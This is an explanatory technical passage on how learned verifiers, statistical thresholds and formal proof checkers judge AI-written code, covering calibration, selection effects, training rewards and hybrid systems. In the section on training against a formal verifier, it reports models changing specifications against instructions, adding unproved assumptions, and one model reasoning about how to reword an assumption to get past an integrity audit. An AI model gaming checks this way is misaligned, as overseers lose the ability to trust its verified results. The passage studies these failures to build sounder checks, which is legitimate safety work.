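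The gap between benchmarks and real use can be even larger. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on benchmark trajectories and used them to predict what happened to agents' code in real projects. The AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A verifier trained on real outcomes reached 0.69.

### Measuring calibration

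AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a team halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a program with a 90% chance of being correct would score 0.45. Calibration needs its own measure, commonly the expected calibration error. To calculate it, evaluators group programs by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct programs, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more.

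Here is an invented example with 1,000 programs:

| Score | Programs | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.8 | 500 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. On average, the scores are off by 8 percentage points.

A low figure can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the 500 programs in the last row solve familiar tasks and 98% of them are correct, while the other half solve unfamiliar tasks and 72% are correct. The row would look the same, but a score of 0.93 would be too low for the first half and far too high for the second.

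On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, Shum and colleagues' verifier had a calibration error of 0.047, compared with 0.283 and 0.139 for the two earlier reward models. All three separated correct from wrong attempts about equally well, so the main improvement was in how closely the scores matched the actual chance of being correct. Calibration error also fell with more training data, from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

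The ratio of successes to failures in the training data also affected the error. With two successes for every failure, the error on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts was 0.121. With one success for every eight failures, it was 0.541, although the AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738. A likely reason is that a verifier trained mostly on failures learns to give low scores. If its scores averaged one in nine, the share of successes in that training mix, while about two thirds of the attempts succeeded, they would be too low by about 0.56. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error did not rise steadily across the mixes in between.

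### The same verifier on harder work

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. How far a user can trust an accepted program also depends on how many programs were correct to begin with. If *c* is that share, Bayes' rule gives:

P(correct | accepted) = 0.95*c* / (0.95*c* + 0.10(1 − *c*))

A hypothetical verifier accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If 1,500 of 2,000 programs are correct, it accepts 1,425 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct with probability 1,425/1,475, or 0.97. If the tasks are harder and only 400 of 2,000 programs are correct, it accepts 380 correct programs and 160 wrong ones, and the probability falls to 380/540, or 0.70.

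| Verifier | 75% of programs correct | 20% of programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of correct and 10% of wrong programs | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Accepts 85% of correct and 36% of wrong programs, as Hu and Chong's model did | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The first verifier would have to cut its false-accept rate from 10% to about 0.8% for its acceptances to be as reliable on the harder tasks as on the easier ones. Its error rates may instead get worse, because harder tasks can also produce subtler errors. If it accepted 30% of the wrong programs on the harder tasks, only 44% of the programs it accepted would be correct.

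A calibrated score partly reflects how often programs were correct in the verifier's training data. When a team uses the verifier on harder work, its scores will tend to be too high until the team recalibrates them on examples of that work.

### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A verifier can provide a guarantee even if its scores are badly calibrated. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) does this for programs that contain neural networks, such as a detector that must notice 95% of pedestrians. The method uses labelled examples to choose a safe threshold for the network's score. When the score isn't good enough, the program can return "unknown", which is often called selective prediction.

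For code, a team that wants the verifier to accept at most 5% of wrong programs could proceed like this:

1. Finish training the verifier, and make no further changes to it.
2. Collect programs for the kind of task that it will face, leaving out any that it trained on.
3. Determine carefully which programs are wrong, and continue until there are 199 wrong ones.
4. Sort these 199 by score, and use the tenth-highest score as the threshold.
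5. Accept a new program only if it scores above the threshold. Otherwise, return "unknown" and send the task to a person.

This is a simple form of conformal prediction, which works for any verifier, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. If a new wrong program comes from the same source as the 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The verifier accepts it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of happening.

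The 5% is an average over the sets of examples the team might have collected, and an unlucky set could produce a threshold that is too low. Bastani's guarantees therefore also include the probability that the examples were misleading. To be 95% confident that the verifier accepts no more than 5% of wrong programs, the team would need to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth.

The guarantee limits the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many programs were correct to begin with. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong programs and, because of the high threshold, only half of the correct ones. If 75% of all programs are correct, about 3% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 20% are correct, about 29% of the accepted ones are wrong.

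The guarantee also holds only if future programs and the held-out ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A new generator, a new kind of project or a change in what users ask for can break this condition, and the verifier gives no warning. The drop from 52% to 22% in the experiments with probes shows how large the effect can be. Faulty labels also weaken the guarantee, because any wrong programs that the tests in step 3 miss have no influence on the threshold.

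A weak verifier can meet any limit on errors by returning "unknown" most of the time, but people then have to handle those tasks. On HumanEval, Li and colleagues could raise their threshold until every program their system returned was correct, but the share of solvable problems for which it returned a correct program then fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. If they tolerated errors in 10% of its answers, the share was 90.7%.

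### What a record without errors shows

If a verifier has an error rate of *p*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

If a team checks 300 randomly chosen accepted programs and finds them all correct, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of wrong ones. For a limit of one in a million, the team would need about three million checks without an error. The checks must also be independent. Three hundred patches to one project may share the same conventions and hidden problem, so they provide less evidence than one patch to each of 300 projects.

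For example, the perfect result of Li and colleagues at that threshold can cover at most 72 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Even if those were independent trials, the rule would only put the error rate below about 4%. They also found the threshold using results on the same problems, which further weakens the evidence.

A statistical guarantee describes an average over tasks, so the error rate on one kind of task could be much higher. Suppose 1% of accepted programs are wrong. The errors might be spread evenly, or they might all fall among the 2% of accepted programs that involve concurrency, in which case half of those would be wrong. The 1% figure would then greatly understate the risk for a concurrent program. A proof that `largest` meets its specification is about that one program, so it remains valid even if later tasks are completely different.

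A learned verifier's average error rate on held-out programs can include misunderstood requests, because people can label those programs by whether they did what users wanted. This is one advantage over a proof, which leaves out such misunderstandings unless somebody also checks the specification.

### Qualities that people seldom formalise

A formal specification can require that a function return the largest element, but it would rarely require that the code be easy to read, follow the project's conventions, or leave unrelated files alone. Learned verifiers can try to judge these things, although evidence on how well they do it is limited.

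Wang and colleagues trained a verifier partly on real outcomes. It reads everything from a user's request until the agent stops work, then predicts whether the work will succeed. It also predicts 24 features, such as misunderstood intent, ignored instructions and changes beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI's o3 labelled these features in about 150,000 pieces of work. The main measure of success was code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final version the project accepted. Only 4% of the pieces of work had a code survival label, so most of the training signal came from o3's labels.

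An AUC of 0.69 means that the verifier can find some of the work that people will throw away, but it will often be wrong. Among the individual features, faults such as an incomplete implementation went with success rates 15 to 21 percentage points lower on benchmarks, but the differences were smaller and less certain in real projects. Survival is also an imperfect measure, because a bug survives if nobody notices it.

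*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fit with a codebase by comparing performance fixes that maintainers merged with ones they rejected from the same agent in the same project. A language model judge could detect when a fix added machinery the problem did not need. In one case, it ranked a merged fix that added seven lines above a rejected one that introduced global caches and whose claimed savings nobody had measured. Simple measures could not replace this kind of reading. The merged fix was the smaller one in 23 of 40 pairs, little better than chance. The sample is small, and maintainers also reject code for reasons unrelated to its quality.

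The closest evidence on how well learned judges assess readability concerns summaries of code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo, a model now long out of date, often misjudged whether a function was correct but rated summaries much as people did. A learned judge may be more dependable on matters of taste than on correctness, though rating a summary is easier than predicting whether a programmer will understand the code a year later.

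## What happens when code is selected or trained to pass the check

Researchers usually measure a verifier's error rate on programs that were not chosen for their scores. But many systems generate several programs for each task and keep one the verifier accepts, and developers train models by rewarding programs that pass. Both practices favour any program that passes, including wrong ones, so the verifier may accept far more wrong programs than its measured error rate suggests.

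### Twenty attempts at one task

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of faulty programs. A model makes 20 attempts at a task that is too hard for it, and all 20 are faulty. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the verifier rejects all 20 with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12. With probability 0.88 it accepts at least one, and the user receives a faulty program that has passed the check.

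The probability that the verifier accepts at least one faulty attempt is lower if the attempts share faults. If all 20 contain the same fault and the verifier treats them alike, it accepts all or none of them, so the probability is 0.10. If they contain five different faults, each in four attempts, the probability is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.41. The verifier accepts two of the 20 attempts on average in all three cases, but when attempts share faults, those errors fall on fewer tasks. Trying again doesn't help the user on those tasks, because the verifier accepts the same fault every time.

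Selection also weakens a statistical guarantee. If a threshold accepts 5% of wrong programs, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 independent wrong attempts. To guarantee that this chance is at most 5%, however the attempts' faults are related, the threshold must accept no more than 0.25% of wrong programs (5% ÷ 20). A team using conformal prediction would need at least 399 known wrong programs to set such a threshold. With only 399, it would have to reject any program that scored no higher than the best of them, which would probably rule out many correct programs too.

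### Why more attempts can make the results worse

Suppose a team has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. On the easy tasks, 90% of attempts are correct, and on the hard ones, 1% are. The verifier accepts every correct program, and each faulty program has an independent 10% chance of being accepted. The system returns the first program that the verifier accepts.

| Average result for 100 tasks | One attempt per task | No limit on attempts |
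|---|---|---|
| Correct programs returned | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| Faulty programs returned | 5.5 | 46.0 |
| Share of returned programs that are faulty | 11% | 46% |

The system finishes most easy tasks on the first attempt, so nearly all later attempts go to hard tasks. On those tasks, faulty programs that pass the check outnumber correct ones by about ten to one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in models that are long out of date. The models solved short Python tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The benchmarks' original tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites showed which accepted programs were wrong. The share of false accepts rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

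They also penalized false accepts. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all.

Weaker models had more false accepts, which limited how much extra attempts could help. For some of them, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues exempted proof checkers from this limit because a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so failed attempts only take time.

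The tests for newer agents also accept some wrong patches. Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong patch.

### Training on a leaky test suite

In reinforcement learning for code, a model makes several attempts at each task, tests determine the reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the tests miss a fault, they miss it every time, so training can keep rewarding the same wrong program. Random errors are less harmful because they tend to average out. Zhang cites one study in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training, and another, on arithmetic, in which systematic false accepts sometimes made training collapse.

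Zhang's main experiment measured the effect of the gaps that an ordinary test suite already has. Zhang registered the main hypotheses in advance, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 250 MBPP tasks. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and Zhang scored both on 292 other tasks with the larger kind of test suite.

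The version with the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the other tasks, the version with the larger suites scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to count a gap below 1.5 points as harmless. So the weak tests made the model look better than it was, but did little measurable damage to its ability.

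A test that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would be most prone to rewarded false accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. Tasks with a higher share tended to have more false accepts rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the sample contained any such failures, 45.9% of the attempts rewarded in training failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

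Zhang examined all 2,821 of those attempts and classified 48% as containing real bugs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected.

The share of false accepts among rewarded attempts did not grow during training, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes instead of teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. The reward did little to guide the model toward those gaps, because correct and wrong programs that passed received the same reward. However, in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false accept, so training on those groups encouraged only wrong code.

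Two other small models gave broadly similar results during training. Runs of 800 steps also showed no growth, though the evidence was strong for only one of the two models Zhang tried. The experiment can't settle what happens with large agents on long tasks. Zhang cites other work in which models' exploitation of flawed rewards increased as training went on.

### Filters that reject too much

Developers also use tests to decide which generated programs go into a model's training data. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, describe a "verification ceiling", meaning that the model can learn only from programs that pass the tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included 70,000 programs. Another model had written both these programs and the tests that filtered them.

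Requiring each program to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average score by 3 percentage points, but requiring three or four lowered the score. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate comparison of two training sets whose programs had to pass only 60% of their tests, the set with more hard problems led to a score 6 points higher than the set with more easy problems.

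Filtering still helped. With the same problems, training on programs that passed raised the score by 3 points compared with training on programs that failed. Using tests written to cover edge cases added another 3 points over basic tests. Accepting programs that failed a few tests also helped when the tests covered edge cases, but with basic tests it let in too many bad programs.

A proof checker could narrow the training data in a similar way, because it would favour programs that are easy to prove correct.

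### Learned judges as rewards

A learned judge can detect a fault that no test covers and accept a correct program that a bad test rejects. Gureja and colleagues gained 2 to 4 points by loosening the pass requirement or by using a language model judge as a softer filter, which corrected some of the tests' mistakes.

The danger is greater when the judge's score is the reward. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Zhou in which models trained against a language model judge that had no reference answers. The judge's scores rose by more than the quality of the work justified, on both code and contest mathematics. Scores were also inflated when Zhou left the model unchanged and picked the highest-scoring of several attempts. This fits the finding from leaky tests that selection alone is enough to favor outputs that already contain errors, so a team can't avoid the problem just by leaving the verifier out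 of training.

### Training against a formal verifier

If the proof rules are sound, a model can't get a false theorem accepted by producing many bad proofs. Selection or training can instead favor outputs that exploit weaknesses in the statement being proved, the assumptions the proof may use, or the checker's code. A model can earn the reward without doing the task by changing the statement or assuming what it was supposed to prove.

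In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward with these risks in mind. In their main task, the model receives a fixed specification and has up to 20 turns to write the code and its proof, with feedback from the verifier. An "integrity audit" then examines each submission, and its verdict overrides the verifier's.

| Submission | Score |
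|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| None | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

The score for a partial proof is the weighted share of obligations that the model has proved. Suppose `largest` has only two obligations, weighted equally: the result is in the list, and no element exceeds it. An attempt that proves one of them scores 0.5. The researchers count the obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

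Training raised the share of held-out tasks that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, from 66.1% to 93.5%. With an all-or-nothing reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. When every attempt at a task fails, an all-or-nothing reward scores them all the same, even if some came closer. The figures are probably a little high, because the researchers reported whichever version of the model did best on the held-out tasks. This mild selection for the check affected both rewards and can't easily explain a gap of 22 points.

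Ma and colleagues also tried training a second network to predict the reward, a common technique in reinforcement learning. The model's training reward rose, but the model solved fewer held-out tasks. They attribute this to the second network, which learned to predict the large penalties from superficial features and made little use of how much of the proof was complete. A learned predictor can therefore harm training even when a formal verifier supplies the reward.

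Another experiment shows the limits of proving properties of a model of the code. For each bug report from a real project, the agent had to write a verified program that captured the required behaviour and a patch for the project itself. Hidden tests checked the patch. In runs without a second model to help with proofs, the share of complete proofs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the share of working patches showed no clear trend. In runs with the second model, both shares rose, with working patches going from 59.6% to 72.5%.

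### What an integrity audit checks

The audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. The model may change the layout or comments, but the audit rejects a weaker postcondition, a stricter precondition or a missing clause. It also rejects any command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, unless the task's author put it there.

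Before training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. Some of these failures may have been careless edits rather than attempts to get around the task. By the end of training, the largest model's failure rate was close to zero.

In one recorded case, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and added an unproved assumption. The verifier then reported that every obligation had been met, but the audit rejected the submission. On its next turn, the model reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

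The audit's comparison of specifications is stronger than its search for forbidden commands, because the comparison has the right answer to check against. The search relies on a list, and a model could exploit anything the list leaves out. A low failure rate therefore shows only that the model has stopped using the shortcuts the audit recognises.

### Lean's comparator

Lean's *Comparator* performs a similar job for proofs from an untrusted source. Someone the user trusts writes a file that states the theorem without a proof. The untrusted party, which may be an AI, supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then checks that:

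- the two statements match, along with every definition they depend on;
- the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted;
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

Comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop the file from altering anything else. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the file that contains the statement, and everything that file imports. The user also has to trust the kernel or, if the optional second checker nanoda is used, trust that at least one of the two is right.

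On a Lean discussion forum, Rute (2025) had called for such a tool but warned that it would be useful only if the reference statement was correct. Rute wanted somebody to write the statement independently of the solution, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect it by hand.

The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, met these conditions in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the statement was already in Lean's mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Comparator and a second tool confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker, nanoda, needed only about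 28 minutes.

Software is harder because the solver also supplies the program. For `largest`, the trusted file would state that the function meets its specification but leave the function itself blank. Comparator's term for such a blank is a "definition hole". If the specification is too weak, a wrong function can pass, so Lean's documentation says that solutions that fill these holes always need an additional check, possibly by a person.

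#### Bugs in the checker

A model could also earn the reward through a bug in the proof checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became much better at finding them. Breitner, who created the verified checker con-leche, has not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

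By contrast, models altered specifications in a large share of the early submissions that Ma and colleagues recorded, even though the instructions prohibited it. For now, protecting the specification seems more urgent than finding more kernel bugs, although more capable models could change this. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean's checkers, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and uses the number of valid proofs they reject and their speed only to break ties.

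### How repairs compare

When people have reviewed and settled a specification in advance, only three things need defending: the specification, the permitted assumptions, and the checker with its surrounding software. Repairs to them also last. After fixing a kernel bug, developers can recheck old proofs with the new version to find any that relied on the bug. Once someone adds "the result is in the list" to the specification of `largest`, no function that violates that condition can have a valid proof.

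Improving a few test suites can also prevent many false accepts, although each suite still covers only some inputs. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded false accepts.

A learned verifier can be wrong about any program. Its developers can train it to reject programs it wrongly accepted, but this may change its scores for other programs, including ones it used to judge correctly. They have no list of its remaining weak points. If a code-writing model then trains against the new version, it may learn to favour a different set of errors. A team can reduce the damage by limiting the number of attempts and by checking a random sample of accepted programs with a method not used in selection or training.

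The advantage of the formal check depends on the model not controlling the specification. Suppose the model also writes the specifications, and a learned judge decides whether each one matches the user's request. If the judge wrongly approves 10% of faulty specifications, it will approve at least one of 20 independent faulty ones with probability 0.88. The model's code may then come with a valid proof that it meets a faulty specification.

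## Systems that combine learned prediction with symbolic checks

Whether a mixed system can offer a guarantee depends on which decisions it leaves to the learned part. Having a learned judge approve the specification and a proof checker verify the code is riskier than other combinations, because the judge can approve a wrong specification, and the proof would then show only that the code meets it.

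One of the earliest detailed examples is the system of Li and colleagues, which they named Speculyzer, short for "Specification Synthesizer".

### How Speculyzer scores a program

Speculyzer handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model writes 100 candidate programs.
2. Working only from the request, the same model writes tests and logical relations. On HumanEval, each program faced an average of about 349 tests and 100 relations.
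3. The system runs every program against every test and relation. It tries each relation on a few inputs that the model suggests.
4. A logistic regression turns the results into a probability that each program is correct.
5. The system discards programs that score below a threshold. It returns the best of the rest with a property that the program satisfies, or returns nothing if no program is left.

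The model writes the tests without seeing the programs, so it can't copy one program's mistake into a test's expected output. It can still misread the request in the same way when it writes the programs and the tests. Li and colleagues added the relations because language models were bad at predicting the output of an unfamiliar program. A model that can't work out the right answer may still be able to state a condition that any right answer must meet.

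The score of a program *p* is:

score(*p*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *θ*<sub>1</sub>*φ*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + *θ*<sub>2</sub>*φ*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) + …

Each *φ* is a measurement of the program and each *θ* is a learned weight. The measurements are:

- the share of the tests that *p* passes;
- the share of the relations that *p* satisfies on the inputs tried;
- the size of *p*'s cluster, which is the number of sampled programs with exactly the same passes and failures, counted separately for tests and relations;
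- the average log-probability that the language model gave to each token of *p*;
- the rank of *p* among the candidates on these measures.

Training chooses the weights that best predict which earlier programs were correct, as judged by the benchmark's own tests.

For a small invented example, suppose the request is for the largest element of a list and the model writes ten programs. It also writes four tests, which expect 3 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [1, 5], -2 for [-5, -2] and 4 for [4, 9, 2]. The last test is wrong, since the answer is 9. The two relations are "the result is in the list" and "no element exceeds the result", and the system tries both on [3, 7, 5] and [-5, -2]. Leaving out the log-probabilities and ranks, let

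*z* = −5 + 4 × (share of tests) + 3 × (share of relations) + 0.2 × (cluster size).

| Program returns | Copies | Tests passed | Relations satisfied | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest element | 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Largest, starting from 0 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| First element | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | −1.3 | 0.21 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system returns a correct program that failed the faulty test. A system that required every test to pass would return nothing.

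Suppose the model doesn't generate a check that uses a list with only negative numbers. Without [-5, -2], the start-from-zero program passes and fails the same checks as the correct one, so both fall into a single cluster of nine. The weaker checks raise the score to 0.92 for both, and only the log-probabilities could separate them.

#### Choosing by agreement

Other systems of the time used simpler rules. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, grouped programs that gave the same outputs and preferred the largest groups. This works if correct programs tend to agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. If six of the ten programs in the example wrongly started from zero and only three were correct, the largest group would be wrong, but the weights would still favour the correct programs because they pass more checks.

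Li and colleagues consider CodeT the closest system to Speculyzer. CodeT also generated both programs and tests, but it was meant to choose a better program, whereas Speculyzer was meant to estimate how likely the program was to be correct. On HumanEval, Speculyzer's first choice was correct for 85.7% of problems, compared with 74.8% in CodeT's published results and 37.5% for a random candidate. On MBPP, the figures were 70.5% for Speculyzer, 67.7% for CodeT and 44.6% for a random candidate.

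Part of Speculyzer's lead depended on having labelled examples of similar problems. When Li and colleagues trained the weights on MBPP and tested them on HumanEval, its first choice was correct 76% of the time, barely above CodeT. That ten-point drop is large for a system meant mainly to provide reliable scores, though Li and colleagues describe the results of such transfers as similar.

### What Speculyzer's results were worth

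Raising the threshold increases precision, the share of returned programs that are correct. It also lowers recall, the share of solvable problems for which the system returns a correct program. A problem counts as solvable if at least one of the 100 candidates is correct, as was the case for 92.1% of HumanEval and 84.8% of MBPP. The published rates imply roughly these results for every 100 problems:

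| Benchmark and precision | Programs returned | Correct | Wrong | Solvable problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 90% (recall 90.7%) | 93 | 84 | 9 | 9 |
| HumanEval, 100% (recall 44.4%) | 41 | 41 | 0 | 51 |
| MBPP, 90% (recall 43%) | 40 | 36 | 4 | 48 |

The difference between the benchmarks is large. Some HumanEval requests include example inputs and outputs, which give the system a few reliable tests. MBPP requests don't, so Speculyzer depended more on tests that the model had generated.

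The row without errors covers only about 67 programs (92.1% of 164 problems, times 44.4%), so by the rule of three the true error rate could be as high as about 4.5%. Li and colleagues used cross-validation, so the weights were never fitted to the problem being scored, but they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

Speculyzer's relations, the closest thing it has to a formal specification, added less than its tests. With the larger of two Codex models, adding relations to the tests raised recall at 90% precision from 83% to 91% on HumanEval, but only from 41% to 43% on MBPP. With the smaller model, recall fell from 33% to 28% on HumanEval and from 25% to 18% on MBPP, perhaps because that model wrote too many bad relations.

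These results are dated because both Codex models have long been obsolete. Better models could write better relations, but Speculyzer would still only test them on a few inputs rather than prove them. Li and colleagues suggested replacing these tests with proper verification.

A later system similar to Speculyzer starts from existing code. In work presented at a 2025 workshop, Anthropic built an agent that infers properties from a function's comments, name and type annotations, then writes property-based tests for them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python libraries. When a test fails, a person can examine the input that caused the failure and discard the result if the agent misunderstood the function's purpose. If a property is too weak, however, its test may pass despite a bug, leaving no failing input to examine.

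### Can the learned part cause a false accept?

Speculyzer runs explicit checks and uses a learned regression to interpret the results. No single test or relation is a firm requirement, and in the example the system returned a program that had failed a test. This was sensible because the test, which a network had generated, was wrong. But with a badly trained regression, the system could also return a program that fails every check.

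A combined system guarantees a stated property if its symbolic parts, when they work correctly, prevent it from accepting any program that violates the property, whatever mistakes the learned part makes. If a mistake by the learned part could let such a program through, the system offers only an estimate of whether the property holds.

The answer depends on how the system combines the two verdicts. Suppose that of 1,000 wrong programs, 400 can crash and 600 never crash but return wrong results. A sound checker accepts a program only if there is a proof that it never crashes, and a prover finds such a proof for all 600. A learned judge accepts 10% of each group.

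| System accepts a program if | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that can crash |
|---|---|---|
| the proof succeeds | 600 | 0 |
| the judge approves | 100 | 40 |
| both do | 60 | 0 |
| either does | 640 | 40 |

Requiring both a proof and the judge's approval gives the best result. The proof still guarantees that the program cannot crash, and the judge catches most of the wrong results, which the proof does not cover. If the judge's errors got much worse, the system would accept more programs that give wrong results, but still none that can crash. Accepting a program that passes either check loses this guarantee, because the judge can approve a program that has no proof.

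The same system can therefore guarantee one property of a program while providing only statistical evidence for another. This one guarantees that an accepted program won't crash, but not that it does what the user wanted.

### Networks propose and a checker decides

The safest way to use a network is to have a sound checker verify its output. The network can suggest proofs, lemmas or loop invariants, and the checker accepts only those that work. In Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries, Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

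Loop invariants show why wrong suggestions do no harm. Suppose a network proposes five facts about the loop in the correct version of `largest`:

1. *i* is at least 1 and at most *n*.
2. *m* is one of the first *i* elements.
3. None of the first *i* elements exceeds *m*.
4. *m* is at least 0.
5. *m* equals the first element of the list.

The tool first checks which facts hold before the loop starts. The claim that *m* is at least 0 fails for [-5, -2], where *m* starts at -5, so the tool drops it. It then assumes the remaining four facts and checks whether another pass preserves them. The claim that *m* equals the first element fails for [3, 7], where *m* changes from 3 to 7, so the tool drops that too. It checks the remaining three again, in case one of them relied on a dropped fact. All three hold, and together they imply the postcondition.

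The network could have added a hundred more false facts without making the result less sound. But if it leaves out a true fact, the tool may reject a correct program, and the network or a person then has to try again.

A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so retries add computing time but no risk of accepting a bad proof. If a model finds a valid proof in 5% of independent attempts, it needs 20 attempts on average. Over the same number of attempts, a learned verifier that wrongly accepts 10% of faulty programs has an 88% chance of accepting at least one, if all 20 programs are faulty and independent.

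A prover can also divide the work by difficulty, so that an automatic solver handles the routine obligations and a language model writes proofs for the rest. As long as the checker verifies everything, a poor division affects only speed and the number of programs that get a proof. The guarantee also requires that the language model not change the specification or the permitted assumptions.

### Scores decide what to try first

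A learned score can also determine which proof steps a system tries first. Searching for a proof means repeatedly choosing a next step, often from many options. If a proof takes six steps with ten options at each, there are a million possible sequences. If the score always ranks the right step in its top two, the system can try only those two at each step, which leaves 64 sequences.

A wrong score can keep the system from finding a proof, but the checker still rejects every invalid proof. For example, if the score ranks a necessary step third and the search considers only the top two, the search fails and the program remains unproved even though a proof exists.

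Li and colleagues had the smaller Codex model attempt each problem first and called the larger one only if their score suggested that the smaller model had failed. The system solved about as many problems with roughly half as many queries to the larger model.

Their arrangement saved money but was less safe than a proof search. If the learned part scored a wrong program from the small model too highly, the system stopped and returned it. With a formal specification, a team could keep the same order and let a proof checker decide when to stop. The system would then move to the larger model whenever the smaller one had not produced a valid proof, and a high score for a wrong program would do no harm.

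The same distinction applies when a team doesn't have time to prove everything. Suppose a project has 100 functions, ten of them faulty, and the team can attempt proofs for only 20. If it picks functions at random, it will examine two of the faulty ones on average. If it instead picks the 20 that a score ranks as riskiest, and those include seven of the faulty ones, it will examine seven with the same effort. But the team would have no proof for the other 80 functions, three of which are still faulty, and if it ships them because of their low risk scores, it is trusting the score for those functions.

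### Learned judges of fidelity

A proof cannot show that the specification matches what the user wanted, so some systems give this question to a learned judge. *Verus-SpecGym* provides a useful way to write the problem down. Let *R*<sub>I</sub> be the set of input and output pairs that the user would consider correct, and *R*<sub>F</sub> the set that the formal specification allows. For a program *p* and every input *x* that the specification covers, a proof establishes that

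(*x*, *p*(*x*)) is in *R*<sub>F</sub>.

To conclude that the output is what the user wanted, we also need every pair in *R*<sub>F</sub> to be in *R*<sub>I</sub> and the specification to cover every input the user considers valid. The checker cannot establish either condition, so a judge reads the request and estimates whether they hold.

When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in *Verus-SpecGym*, it missed 25.7% of the faulty ones. A specification counted as faulty if it got a concrete test case wrong, so the rate leaves out faults that no test case exposed. The rate may be higher or lower for a judge that did not write the specification, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.3-Codex.

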